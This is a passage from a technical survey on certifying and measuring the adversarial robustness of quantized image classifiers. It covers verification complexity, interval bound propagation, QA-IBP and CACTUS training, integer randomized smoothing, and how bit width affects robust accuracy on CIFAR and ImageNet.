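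The solver took a median of 18 minutes per image at 6 bits and almost nine hours at 10 bits. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) simplified the formulas, mainly by working out in advance which branches of each activation function could never occur. On a 6-bit MNIST network, this cut the median time of completed runs from 2,798 seconds to 5.

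They also proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, whereas verifying real-valued ones is NP-complete. PSPACE contains NP and probably much harder problems too. However, *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that verification is still NP-complete for a quantized network that already has a fixed bit width, so the PSPACE-hardness result does not mean that quantization makes verification fundamentally harder. The problem is in NP because a proposed adversarial example is only as long as the image, and running the network once is enough to check it.

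The stronger hardness result also requires the bit width to be part of the input, written as an ordinary number, so that a few digits can specify numbers billions of bits long. The property to verify must also involve logical operations on individual bits. Robustness needs only linear inequalities, such as one logit exceeding another, and for these the problem stays NP-complete even if the bit width varies. Verifying an 8-bit classifier exactly is therefore hard in the worst case, but no harder in this sense than verifying its full-precision original.

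### Interval bounds through a layer and a quantizer

Interval bound propagation is much faster than an SMT solver, but less precise. For each activation, it computes a lower and an upper bound that hold for every permitted image. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading certified training methods are based on it.

Take a neuron with two integer inputs, 10 and 6, each of which an attacker can change by 1. The weights are 3 and −2, and the bias is 4. The calculation treats each input interval as a centre and a radius:

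centre = 3 · 10 − 2 · 6 + 4 = 22

radius = |3| · 1 + |−2| · 1 = 5

The output therefore lies between 17 and 27. The radius uses absolute weights because the attacker can raise the first input and lower the second.

An integer network then rescales the result and rounds it. If it divides by 4 and rounds down, the interval from 17 to 27 becomes 4 to 6. Rounding is monotone, which means that if a ≤ b, then a never rounds to a higher level than b. Every value between the two ends must therefore land between the rounded ends. Clipping and ReLU are also monotone, so they can be handled the same way.

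Rounding jumps at its thresholds, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Intervals avoid this problem because they bound the values themselves, and the jumps widen an interval by at most one level.

The network is certified for the image if the lower bound of the correct class's logit exceeds the upper bound of every other logit. In the single-pixel example, x lies between 4 and 6. Even without rounding, the bounds are 2.8 to 4.2 for A and 2.6 to 3.9 for B. These intervals overlap, so the method cannot certify the network, although A's logit is always larger. The method loses the information that both logits depend on the same pixel, and in a deep network such losses build up from layer to layer.

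Zonotopes are more elaborate sets that keep track of shared inputs, and *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) applies them to quantization error. But *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) points out that methods of this kind rely on networks being piecewise linear, so they suit the flat steps of a quantizer less well.

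### Training through the bounds

An ordinary network usually has bounds too loose to certify anything. Lechner and colleagues therefore train the network to have tight ones. Their method, QA-IBP, sends the two ends of each interval through the rounded weights, biases and activations. If j is the correct class, l_j the lower bound of its logit and u_i the upper bound of another logit, the loss is

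L = Σ over i ≠ j of max(0, u_i − l_j)

If the correct class has a lower bound of 10 and a wrong class has an upper bound of 13, the pair adds 3 to the loss. The loss is zero once the image is certified. The backward pass uses the straight-through estimator. Adversarial training underestimates the worst loss within the budget because the attack may miss it, whereas this method overestimates it.

The budget grows gradually from 0 to 4 during training, which takes five million steps. Starting with wide intervals would make training unstable.

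### A search that has to end

After training, the verifier starts with the box of all images within the budget and repeats these steps:

1. It computes interval bounds for the box. If they certify the class, it discards the box.
2. Otherwise it runs PGD inside the box. If PGD finds an adversarial example, the search ends.
3. If PGD fails, the verifier splits the box in two along its widest side and examines both halves.

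If no boxes remain, the network is robust for that image. The search must end because a box contains finitely many integer images, whereas with real-valued inputs the splitting could go on indefinitely. Lechner and colleagues prove that it ends by counting the images in each remaining box and summing the squares of these counts. Splitting a box of nine images into four and five reduces its contribution from 81 to 16 + 25 = 41, so the total falls at every step and cannot fall forever. Eventually a box contains a single image, for which the bounds are exact. A tie between logits needs a separate rule, since certification requires a strict lead.

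The guarantee has little practical value for hard images. With a budget of 1, each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image can take three values, so the first box can contain about 10³⁷⁴ images. Lechner and colleagues stopped after 20 seconds per image, and splitting barely helped in that time. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, it reduced the share of undecided images at ε = 4 from 19.23% to 18.51%. Nearly all the certificates came from the first set of bounds, which training had made tight.

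### Certified accuracies

The QA-IBP networks are convolutional, with 8-bit weights and activations. The other rows are the baselines as Lechner and colleagues report them.

| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified, ε = 1 | Certified, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | QA-IBP | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| MNIST | SMT, Henzinger and colleagues | 97.1% | 99% | 53% |
| MNIST | SMT, Giacobbe and colleagues | 97.1% | 92% | 0% |
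| Fashion-MNIST | QA-IBP | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | SMT, Henzinger and colleagues | 85.6% | 76% | 36% |
| Fashion-MNIST | SMT, Giacobbe and colleagues | 85.6% | 44% | 0% |

The baseline figures closely match the number of images, out of samples of 50 to 100, on which the solver finished in time in Henzinger and colleagues' experiments. They are not really certified accuracies, because a solver can also finish by finding an attack, which explains how 99% can exceed the clean accuracy of 97.1%. The solvers also worked on a smaller, 6-bit network that was not trained for certification. The comparison is therefore less precise than the table suggests, but the QA-IBP figures cover the whole test set and do not depend on the comparison.

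On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 4, the verifier certified 59.8% of the images and left 18.5% undecided. True robust accuracy is therefore between 59.8% and 78.3%.

CIFAR-10 was much harder. Depending on the weight decay, which keeps weights small, QA-IBP produced a network with 30.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy at ε = 4, or one with 83.1% clean and no certified accuracy. Lechner and colleagues attribute the difficulty to clipping. If activations must lie between 0 and 15, an interval from −20 to 40 becomes 0 to 15. A small change to the weights then moves neither end, so the gradient is zero and training cannot tighten the bounds. Larger networks failed in the same way.

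### Larger networks since 2025

Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, leave rounding out of the training loop. Their method, CACTUS, treats it as a bounded change to the weights and trains against the worst such change that a gradient search finds. To limit looseness, it computes interval bounds only for a small box around an adversarial example, a technique from an earlier full-precision method called SABR. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a seven-layer network at 8 bits:

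| Training | Clean / certified, ε = 2 | Clean / certified, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| SABR, full precision | 79.2% / 62.8% | 52.4% / 35.1% |
| SABR, 8-bit | 68.3% / 17.9% | 42.2% / 1.1% |
| QA-IBP, 8-bit | 64.5% / 56.9% | 32.6% / 20.8% |
| CACTUS, 8-bit | 71.2% / 58.3% | 49.4% / 28.8% |

CACTUS has the best 8-bit results, though QA-IBP also does far better here than in its original experiments, where it reached at most 34.1% certified accuracy at ε = 1. SABR's collapse seems likely to come from a fault in the conversion or the evaluation. Merely converting its network to 16-bit floating point lowered certified accuracy at ε = 8 from 35.1% to 12.1%, although that conversion normally changes a weight by no more than about 0.05%. In a ResNet-18 at 8 bits and ε = 2, CACTUS beat SABR by only 3.6 points.

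These certificates are also unlikely to apply to an integer network. Xu and Singh used a standard verifier, αβ-CROWN, and do not describe propagating bounds through rounded activations. Their proofs therefore seem to cover a network with rounded weights that otherwise computes in real numbers, which leaves open the gap in the single-pixel example.

The largest test was on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. A ResNet-18 trained with CACTUS had 30.8% clean and 17.3% certified accuracy at 8 bits and ε = 4. None of these methods has produced certificates for a quantized network on full ImageNet.

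### Randomized smoothing in integer arithmetic

Randomized smoothing scales better because it never looks inside the network. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common class. If that class wins with probability at least p under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, no perturbation shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in Euclidean distance can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. Jumps inside the network do not matter, since the guarantee depends only on how often each class wins.

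Ordinary Gaussian noise requires floating-point numbers, which some chips cannot process. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021) uses discrete Gaussian noise instead and looks up Φ⁻¹ in a stored table. (The Lin who wrote *Defensive Quantization* is a different person.) The proof assumes that a weighted sum of discrete Gaussian values is also discrete Gaussian. This is only approximately true, but the error should be tiny when the noise spans dozens of grey levels.

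They tested 8-bit versions of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on Caltech-101, a set of larger photographs. Certified accuracy was close to that of the floating-point networks, with small losses in a few cases. However, they calculated it only over images for which the procedure returned an answer, which can make it higher than certified accuracy calculated the usual way.

The guarantee is also weaker than an interval proof. It relies on a sample of noisy copies, so each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. With 100,000 copies and σ = 0.25, the largest certifiable radius is about 0.95, well below the 1.74 that a perturbation with ε = 8 can reach on CIFAR-10. Larger noise extends the radius but lowers accuracy.

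Certifying one CIFAR-10 image on a desktop processor took 56 seconds with integer arithmetic and 194 seconds with floating point. Integer arithmetic makes smoothing three to five times faster, but smoothing still requires running the network 100,000 times per image, which is impractical on most of the small devices that need quantization.

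## Which bit widths keep robust accuracy on CIFAR and ImageNet

The effect of bit width on robust accuracy depends on how the network was trained and on the size of the perturbations. A network trained without adversarial examples has almost no accuracy left under attack at the usual perturbation budgets, so rounding can barely lower it. At much smaller budgets, the network still classifies some attacked images correctly, and rounding seems to raise that share. An adversarially trained network has more robust accuracy to lose, whether engineers round it after training or train it at low precision from the start.

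The answer differs across these four situations. Li and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement in the literature to such differences in procedure. But they too list the ImageNet benchmark by Xiao and colleagues among the studies showing that fewer bits reduce adversarial robustness, although Xiao and colleagues report the opposite.

Most results in the table come from experiments introduced in earlier sections. Vemparala, Fasfous and colleagues (2021), in *Hardware-Aware Mixed-Precision Neural Networks using In-Train Quantization*, add CIFAR-10 networks with 20 and 56 layers. Like Frickenstein and colleagues, they used FastAT, a form of adversarial training that needs less compute because it replaces PGD with a single gradient step from a random starting point. The last column gives the full-precision network's accuracy under the same attack, and a dash marks an unreported figure.

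| Study | Dataset and network | Training | Bits | ε | Attack | Clean | Under attack | Full precision under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Ordinary | W4A4 | 8 | PGD | 91.2% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Ordinary | W2A2 | 8 | PGD | 87.0% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Frickenstein and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Ordinary | W2A2 | 2 | PGD, 50 steps | 89.6% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
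| Bernhard and colleagues | CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | Ordinary | W2A2 | about 8 | SPSA | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Adversarial, then rounding | W4A4 | 8 | PGD | 76.2% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Adversarial at low precision, robust start | W4A4 | 8 | PGD | 76.2% | 48.5% | 46.3% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Adversarial at low precision, random start | W4A4 | 8 | PGD | 72.2% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
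| Vemparala and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | FastAT | W4A4 | 8 | PGD, 20 steps | 81.9% | 40.6% | – |
| Vemparala and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | FastAT | W2A2 | 8 | PGD, 20 steps | 76.0% | 41.5% | – |
| Vemparala and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | FastAT | W2A2 | 8 | PGD, 20 steps | 82.3% | 47.3% | – |
| Frickenstein and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | FastAT | W4A4 | 8 | PGD, 20 steps | 85.6% | 40.5% | 38.5% |
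| Frickenstein and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | FastAT | W2A2 | 8 | PGD, 20 steps | 81.8% | 46.0% | 38.5% |
| Frickenstein and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | FastAT | W1A1 | 8 | PGD, 20 steps | 75.6% | 44.2% | 38.5% |
| Frickenstein and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | FastAT | three binary bases each | 8 | PGD, 20 steps | 81.7% | 52.0% | 38.5% |
| Lin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adversarial (PGD) | 2-bit activations | probably 8 | PGD | 79.0% | 48.9% | 50.5% |
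| Gupta and Ajanthan | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adversarial (PGD) | 1-bit weights | 8 | PGD, rescaled logits | – | 39.3–42.1% | 47.2% |
| Frickenstein and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | FastAT | W2A2 | 8 | PGD, 20 steps | 54.9% | 22.5% | 23.6% |
| Xiao and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | W2A2 | 0.5 | PGD | 66.0% | 33.0% | 14.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | W2A2 | small | All attacks together | 66.0% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
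| Frickenstein and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | W2A2 | 2 | PGD, 50 steps | 60.0% | 0.03% | 0.07% |

Comparisons of robust accuracy between studies are unreliable. Li et al. and Vemparala et al. both trained a ResNet-20 adversarially at W4A4 with the PACT quantizer and attacked it at ε = 8. One group got 48.5% robust and 76.2% clean accuracy, and the other got 40.6% and 81.9%. The training recipe alone changed robust accuracy by about eight points, more than most changes of bit width do within a single study.

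### Undefended networks at very small budgets

Li and colleagues attacked ordinary ResNet-20 networks with 20-step PGD at a budget of 1. Compared with full precision, rounding only the activations to 2 bits raised accuracy under attack by 33.5 points, and rounding only the weights to 2 bits raised it by 7.3 points.

Part of the 33.5-point gain could be real, since an activation at zero can absorb a perturbation of one grey level. But the larger gain comes from rounding the activations, which also makes an attacker's gradients unreliable, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on the true gain.

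The advantage shrinks quickly as the budget grows. Frickenstein and colleagues attacked ordinary ResNet-20 networks at ε = 2, using PGD with the most damaging of three step sizes. After 50 steps, accuracy was 0.8% at full precision, 1.3% at W4A4 and 3.3% at W2A2. In the deeper ResNet-56, accuracy was higher at full precision (3.5%) than at either lower width (2.0% for both).

Binary and multi-bit networks did somewhat better, with the ResNet-20 versions keeping between 6% and 13% accuracy under attack. Accuracy rose with more weight bases and fell with more activation bases. A network with three weight bases and one activation base kept 12.5%, but one with the numbers swapped kept 8.0%. Frickenstein and colleagues attribute this to the extra gradient information that each added activation base passes to the attacker. If so, the first network kept more accuracy only because the attack on it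 was weaker.

Their ResNet-56 results also include two fully binary networks, with one-bit weights and activations and the same number of bit operations. One kept 15.5% robust accuracy and the other 7.6%. Because both have the same bit width, the gap must come from how the two methods scale and train their weights, or from chance.

### RobustMQ on ImageNet

Xiao and colleagues ran the largest comparison on ImageNet. They fine-tuned four convolutional architectures with each of three quantizers (DoReFa, PACT and LSQ) at 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits, starting each architecture from the same full-precision weights. Of the 48 networks, 12 failed to converge. Nine of those were at 2 bits, so the 2-bit results come from only three networks.

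None of the networks were adversarially trained. The attacks were FGSM, AutoAttack and three versions of PGD, which limit the perturbation's largest change (ℓ∞), Euclidean length (ℓ2) or total absolute change (ℓ1). Xiao and colleagues tried three budget sizes, but accuracy fell almost to zero at the two larger ones, so their main results use the smallest, which is 0.5 for the ℓ∞ versions of FGSM and PGD.

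These are the results for LSQ. An image counts in the "all attacks" columns only if it survives every attack.

| Bits | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, all attacks | ResNet-50 clean | ResNet-50, PGD | ResNet-50, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.0% | 33.0% | 3.7% | 69.8% | 48.3% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 70.5% | 21.3% | 1.8% | 77.0% | 37.8% | 7.2% |
| 6 | 71.1% | 17.5% | 1.5% | 77.4% | 30.9% | 4.4% |
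| 8 | 71.3% | 16.2% | 1.4% | 77.5% | 28.0% | 3.5% |
| Full precision | 71.1% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 76.6% | 25.3% | 3.0% |

Accuracy under attack rises steadily as bit width decreases, but for ResNet-18, the advantage of using 2 bits drops from 19 points under PGD to 2.4 points when all attacks are included.

This looks like gradient masking, but the drop alone doesn't prove it. The combined figure includes perturbations in other norms, which may be stronger. The full-precision ResNet-18 also falls, from 14.0% to 1.3%, and it has no rounding that could mask its gradients.

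Xiao and colleagues report that LSQ does better than DoReFa and PACT under FGSM and PGD but is more vulnerable to AutoAttack. In the 2-bit ResNet-18, LSQ has 33.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 26.6% for DoReFa, but only 3.7% under all attacks, compared with 5.6% for DoReFa. This reversal under a stronger attack suggests that PGD was working badly on the LSQ networks.

The 2-bit ResNet-50 still has an advantage, with 11.1% accuracy under all attacks against 3.0% at full precision. With 50,000 validation images, this gap is far too large to be due to chance. The natural next test would use adversarial examples transferred from the full-precision network, but the benchmark has none.

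Fine-tuning may also have raised robust accuracy. The 8-bit MobileNetV2 with LSQ scored 20.4% under PGD, against 8.8% for the full-precision original, with almost identical clean accuracy. Rounding weights to 8 bits leaves the network's function nearly unchanged, so the extra training probably accounts for most of that gain. The original's 8.8% is therefore too low a baseline, and a fair control would be a full-precision network with the same extra training. The extra training doesn't explain the further rise from 8 bits to 2.

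Half a grey level is also an unusual attack limit, because an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store so small a change. It is an eighth of the usual ImageNet budget. When Frickenstein and colleagues attacked ordinary ResNet-18 networks at ε = 2, every version, including the binary and multi-bit ones, kept less than 1% accuracy.

### Undefended networks at the usual budgets

At ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, ordinarily trained networks have almost no robust accuracy at any bit width. Among the ordinarily trained ResNet-20 networks that Li and colleagues tested, the highest accuracy under PGD was 0.02%.

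Bernhard and colleagues reached the same result with attacks that don't use the network's gradients. When only the weights were quantized, SPSA and ZOO reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to zero at every bit width from 1 to 4. When the activations were quantized too, only the 1-bit network kept any accuracy under SPSA.

The perturbations in the Carlini–Wagner attack's successful examples had an average Euclidean length of 0.58 at full precision, and 0.60, 0.55 and 0.60 at 4, 3 and 2 bits. Images therefore seem to lie about as close to the decision boundary after rounding as before. At 1 bit, the average rose to 0.78, which is less than half the length that a budget of 8 allows.

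The results on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, are harder to interpret. Accuracy under SPSA was 1% at full precision, 4% at 4 bits, 7% at 3 bits, 14% at 2 bits and 40% at 1 bit. Bernhard and colleagues attacked 1,000 images, so chance accounts for only about one percentage point either way. But the Carlini–Wagner perturbations were almost the same length at full precision (0.64) and 2 bits (0.67), and that attack left 3% accuracy or less at every width above 1 bit. It is therefore more likely that SPSA has trouble with coarse activations than that lower precision makes the network more robust. The Carlini–Wagner examples don't settle the question, because they often change individual pixels by more than the SPSA budget.

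### Robust networks rounded after training

Li and colleagues give the most complete series of results for adversarially trained networks, using a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 under PGD at ε = 8. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Bits per weight and activation | Rounded after training | Adversarial training, robust start | Adversarial training, random start | Distillation, robust start |
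|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 77.1% / 46.4% | 77.5% / 46.3% | 76.3% / 46.8% | 76.7% / 47.9% |
| 8 | 77.0% / 46.6% | 77.4% / 47.4% | 74.4% / 46.8% | 76.7% / 48.2% |
| 6 | 77.0% / 47.7% | 77.6% / 47.6% | 74.0% / 46.5% | 76.4% / 48.5% |
| 4 | 76.2% / 47.8% | 76.2% / 48.5% | 72.2% / 45.8% | 74.4% / 45.1% |
| 2 | failed | failed | failed | not given |

In the paper's table for rounding after training, clean accuracy falls as the bit width decreases, but robust accuracy rises from 46.4% to 47.8%. This contradicts the paper's text and summary of trends, which both state that robustness and accuracy decrease with the bit width.

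Whether a rise of 1.4 points means anything depends partly on the number of test images. If a network's true robust accuracy is p, the standard error of a measurement on n images is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.47 and CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the standard error is 0.5 points. For two networks tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference would be 0.7 points, so a difference of 1.4 points would be of borderline statistical significance.

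But both networks saw the same images, which makes the comparison more precise. Only images that exactly one network gets right contribute to the uncertainty. If there are 1,000 such images, the standard error is about √1000 ≈ 32 images, or 0.3 points. The rise is more than four times that, so the choice of test images probably didn't cause it.

PGD fooled 39.7% of the images that the full-precision network classified correctly and 37.2% of those that the 4-bit version classified correctly. This difference doesn't show that the 4-bit network is more robust, because a slightly less effective attack on it would produce the same pattern. Rounding lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.9 points, so it would be surprising if it also made the network harder to attack. The rescaled-logit attack of Gupta and Ajanthan lowered the robust accuracy of a full-precision ResNet-18 by 1.6 points compared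 with plain PGD, so the choice of attack matters as much as the step from 32 bits to 4.

The safer reading is that rounding to 4 bits caused no measurable loss in this network. The result comes from one network with one quantizer, and another combination can do much worse, as in the 3-bit collapse that Song and colleagues saw.

### Networks trained for both

The effect of lower precision on robust accuracy under adversarial training depends on the starting weights. Going from full precision to 4 bits raises robust accuracy by 2.1 points when training starts from robust weights, but lowers it by 1.0 point when training starts from random weights.

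Each of these figures comes from a separate training run, so random variation in training adds to the sampling error. The ± figures in the results of Vemparala and colleagues give some idea of how much. The paper doesn't explain them, but they are probably spreads over several training runs. Clean accuracy also has a ± figure, which repeating an attack could not produce, and some of the figures are too small to be sampling error. The smallest are 0.04 points, a tenth of the sampling error for 10,000 images. For robust accuracy, the ± figures are about 0.3 points in ResNet-20 and 0.2 to 2.3 points in ResNet-56.

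If a similar spread applies to Li and colleagues' ResNet-20, the one-point fall could easily be due to chance. The two-point rise would probably repeat under PGD, though the earlier doubt about the attack still applies. With a random start, clean accuracy falls 4.1 points between full precision and 4 bits, which is much larger than either source of error.

Low precision reduces robust accuracy more clearly in distillation from a robust teacher. With a robust initialization, the student's robust accuracy falls by 3.4 points from 6 bits to 4. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10% and 1% of the training images and found falls of 3.5 and 4.5 points, which strengthens the evidence. The drop is largest with random initialization, when the student has to become robust without seeing any adversarial examples. Its robust accuracy falls from 40.7% at full precision to 34.6% at 4 bits and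 29.9% at 3 bits.

Adversarial training can work at 2 bits. Vemparala and colleagues trained a W2A2 network to 76.0% clean and 41.5% robust accuracy. Li and colleagues used the same architecture and quantizer, but their adversarial training failed at 2 bits from every starting point they tried. The difference may be that Vemparala and colleagues kept the first and last layers at 8 bits.

Going from 4 bits to 2 lowered the clean accuracy of their ResNet-20 by 5.9 points and changed its robust accuracy by less than one point. Their ResNet-56 lost 3.0 points on clean images and gained 5.8 under attack. Frickenstein and colleagues found a similar gain of 5.5 points in the same architecture, but the two papers share several authors and the training method, so this is not independent confirmation.

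The gain may have more to do with FastAT than with rounding. Frickenstein and colleagues' full-precision ResNet-56 has 38.5% robust accuracy, eight points below Li and colleagues' much shallower ResNet-20, although its clean accuracy is seven points higher. A large network that trains on one-step attacks may fit them too closely, and coarse rounding could limit this. Rounding could also mask gradients, which neither paper checks for with transfer attacks. There is no gain at 2 bits on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy is 23.6% at full precision, 22.1% at W4A4 and 22.5% at W2A2.

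Multi-bit networks have the highest robust accuracies in this group, at 50 to 52% on CIFAR-10. In Frickenstein and colleagues' results after adversarial training, going from three weight bases and one activation base to five of each raises clean accuracy from 77.0% to 82.0% but lowers robust accuracy from 52.0% to 50.7%. These figures support their claim that adding bases improves clean accuracy, but not their claim that it also improves robustness.

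### Letting training choose the widths

A network need not use the same bit width in every layer. Vemparala and colleagues let training choose the widths by making the number of quantization steps, U, a trainable quantity. For an activation x with clipping threshold c, the rounded value is

x_q = round( clip(x, from 0 to c) · U / c ) · c / U

With c = 6 and U = 7, this is the 3-bit quantizer with a step of 0.857. U can also take fractional values such as 6.4 or 5.9, so gradient descent can change it gradually. The classification loss pushes U up where rounding does harm, and a penalty on computation pushes it down. Partway through training, the method rounds U to the nearest power of two, which fixes the layer's bit width.

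The penalty can count bit operations, calculated for each multiplication as the number of weight bits times the number of activation bits. A multiplication therefore takes 16 bit operations at W4A4 and 4 at W2A2.

Combined with FastAT, the method used an average of 3.5 bits for weights and 2.9 for activations in ResNet-20. This network needed 36% fewer bit operations than uniform W4A4. Its clean accuracy was about the same (81.7%), and its robust accuracy was 0.9 points higher (41.5%). In ResNet-56, bit operations fell by 48% and clean accuracy by 0.6 points, while robust accuracy rose by 1.4 points to 42.9%.

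Robustness improves only slightly, but the networks need considerably less computation. Under attack, uniform 2-bit rounding matched the learned widths in ResNet-20 and beat them in ResNet-56. The learned widths' advantage over uniform rounding is therefore mainly their higher clean accuracy, by 5.7 points in one network and 2.4 in the other.

### One and two bits with stronger controls

Two experiments on adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks have better checks against gradient masking. In one, the 2-bit ReLU6 network of Lin and colleagues showed no sign of masking. Rounding lowered its accuracy under white-box PGD by 1.6 points, but this drop could be due to chance because the experiment compared only one pair of training runs.

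Gupta and Ajanthan binarized the weights of every layer and left the activations unrounded. They trained the networks with seven-step PGD at ε = 8, using three binarization methods, and then compared different kinds of attack. DeepFool approximates the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it. The Brendel–Bethge attack (BBA) starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves along the boundary towards the original image.

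| Weights | PGD | PGD, rescaled logits (lower of two versions) | DeepFool | BBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 48.7% | 47.2% | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Binary, BinaryConnect | 41.3% | 39.3% | 42.7% | 40.1% |
| Binary, GD-tanh | 42.8% | 42.1% | 44.8% | 42.9% |
| Binary, MD-tanh-S | 41.3% | 40.7% | 43.5% | 40.7% |

Binary weights reduce robust accuracy by 5 to 8.4 points under every attack. Because the attacks give such similar results, this is the most reliable measurement of a loss from low precision on CIFAR-10. The loss is at least ten times the sampling error and appears with all three binarization methods.

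Binary weights may not be the best way to save memory. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, which take up 1.4 megabytes at one bit each. The full-precision ResNet-20 of Li and colleagues has 0.27 million weights, takes up 1.1 megabytes, and reaches 46.4% robust accuracy under PGD. The comparison is rough because the training recipes differ, but it suggests that when storage is fixed, a smaller network at higher precision is worth considering before a large binary one.

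### Adversarially trained networks on ImageNet

Evidence on quantized ImageNet networks with adversarial training is much thinner. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) reviews earlier work and lists one ImageNet study that combines quantization with adversarial training, by Wijayanto and colleagues (2019). They covered Inception-v3, AlexNet and MobileNet-v1 and concluded that quantization can improve robustness. But their method also prunes the networks, which makes the effect of rounding hard to isolate. The attacks were FGSM, its iterated version and transfer attacks.

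The later ODG-Q networks of Tao and Wong were tested only against PGD with large steps, at budgets of 1 and 2. None of the ImageNet studies in this section ran AutoAttack on a robustly trained, quantized network at the usual budget of 4. They all used convolutional networks, whereas the leading full-precision results include very large vision transformers.

The clean accuracies at least suggest the bit width at which robust accuracy would start to fall. In the benchmark of Xiao and colleagues, 4-bit ResNets with LSQ stayed within 0.6 points of full precision or exceeded it. At 2 bits, ResNet-18 lost 5.1 points and ResNet-50 lost 6.8. If robust networks behave similarly, 4 bits would be a reasonable width to try first, but adversarial training might make ImageNet networks more or less tolerant of rounding. One could test this without any new training by rounding a public robust model to W4A4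 and attacking it with AutoAttack and with examples transferred from the unrounded original.
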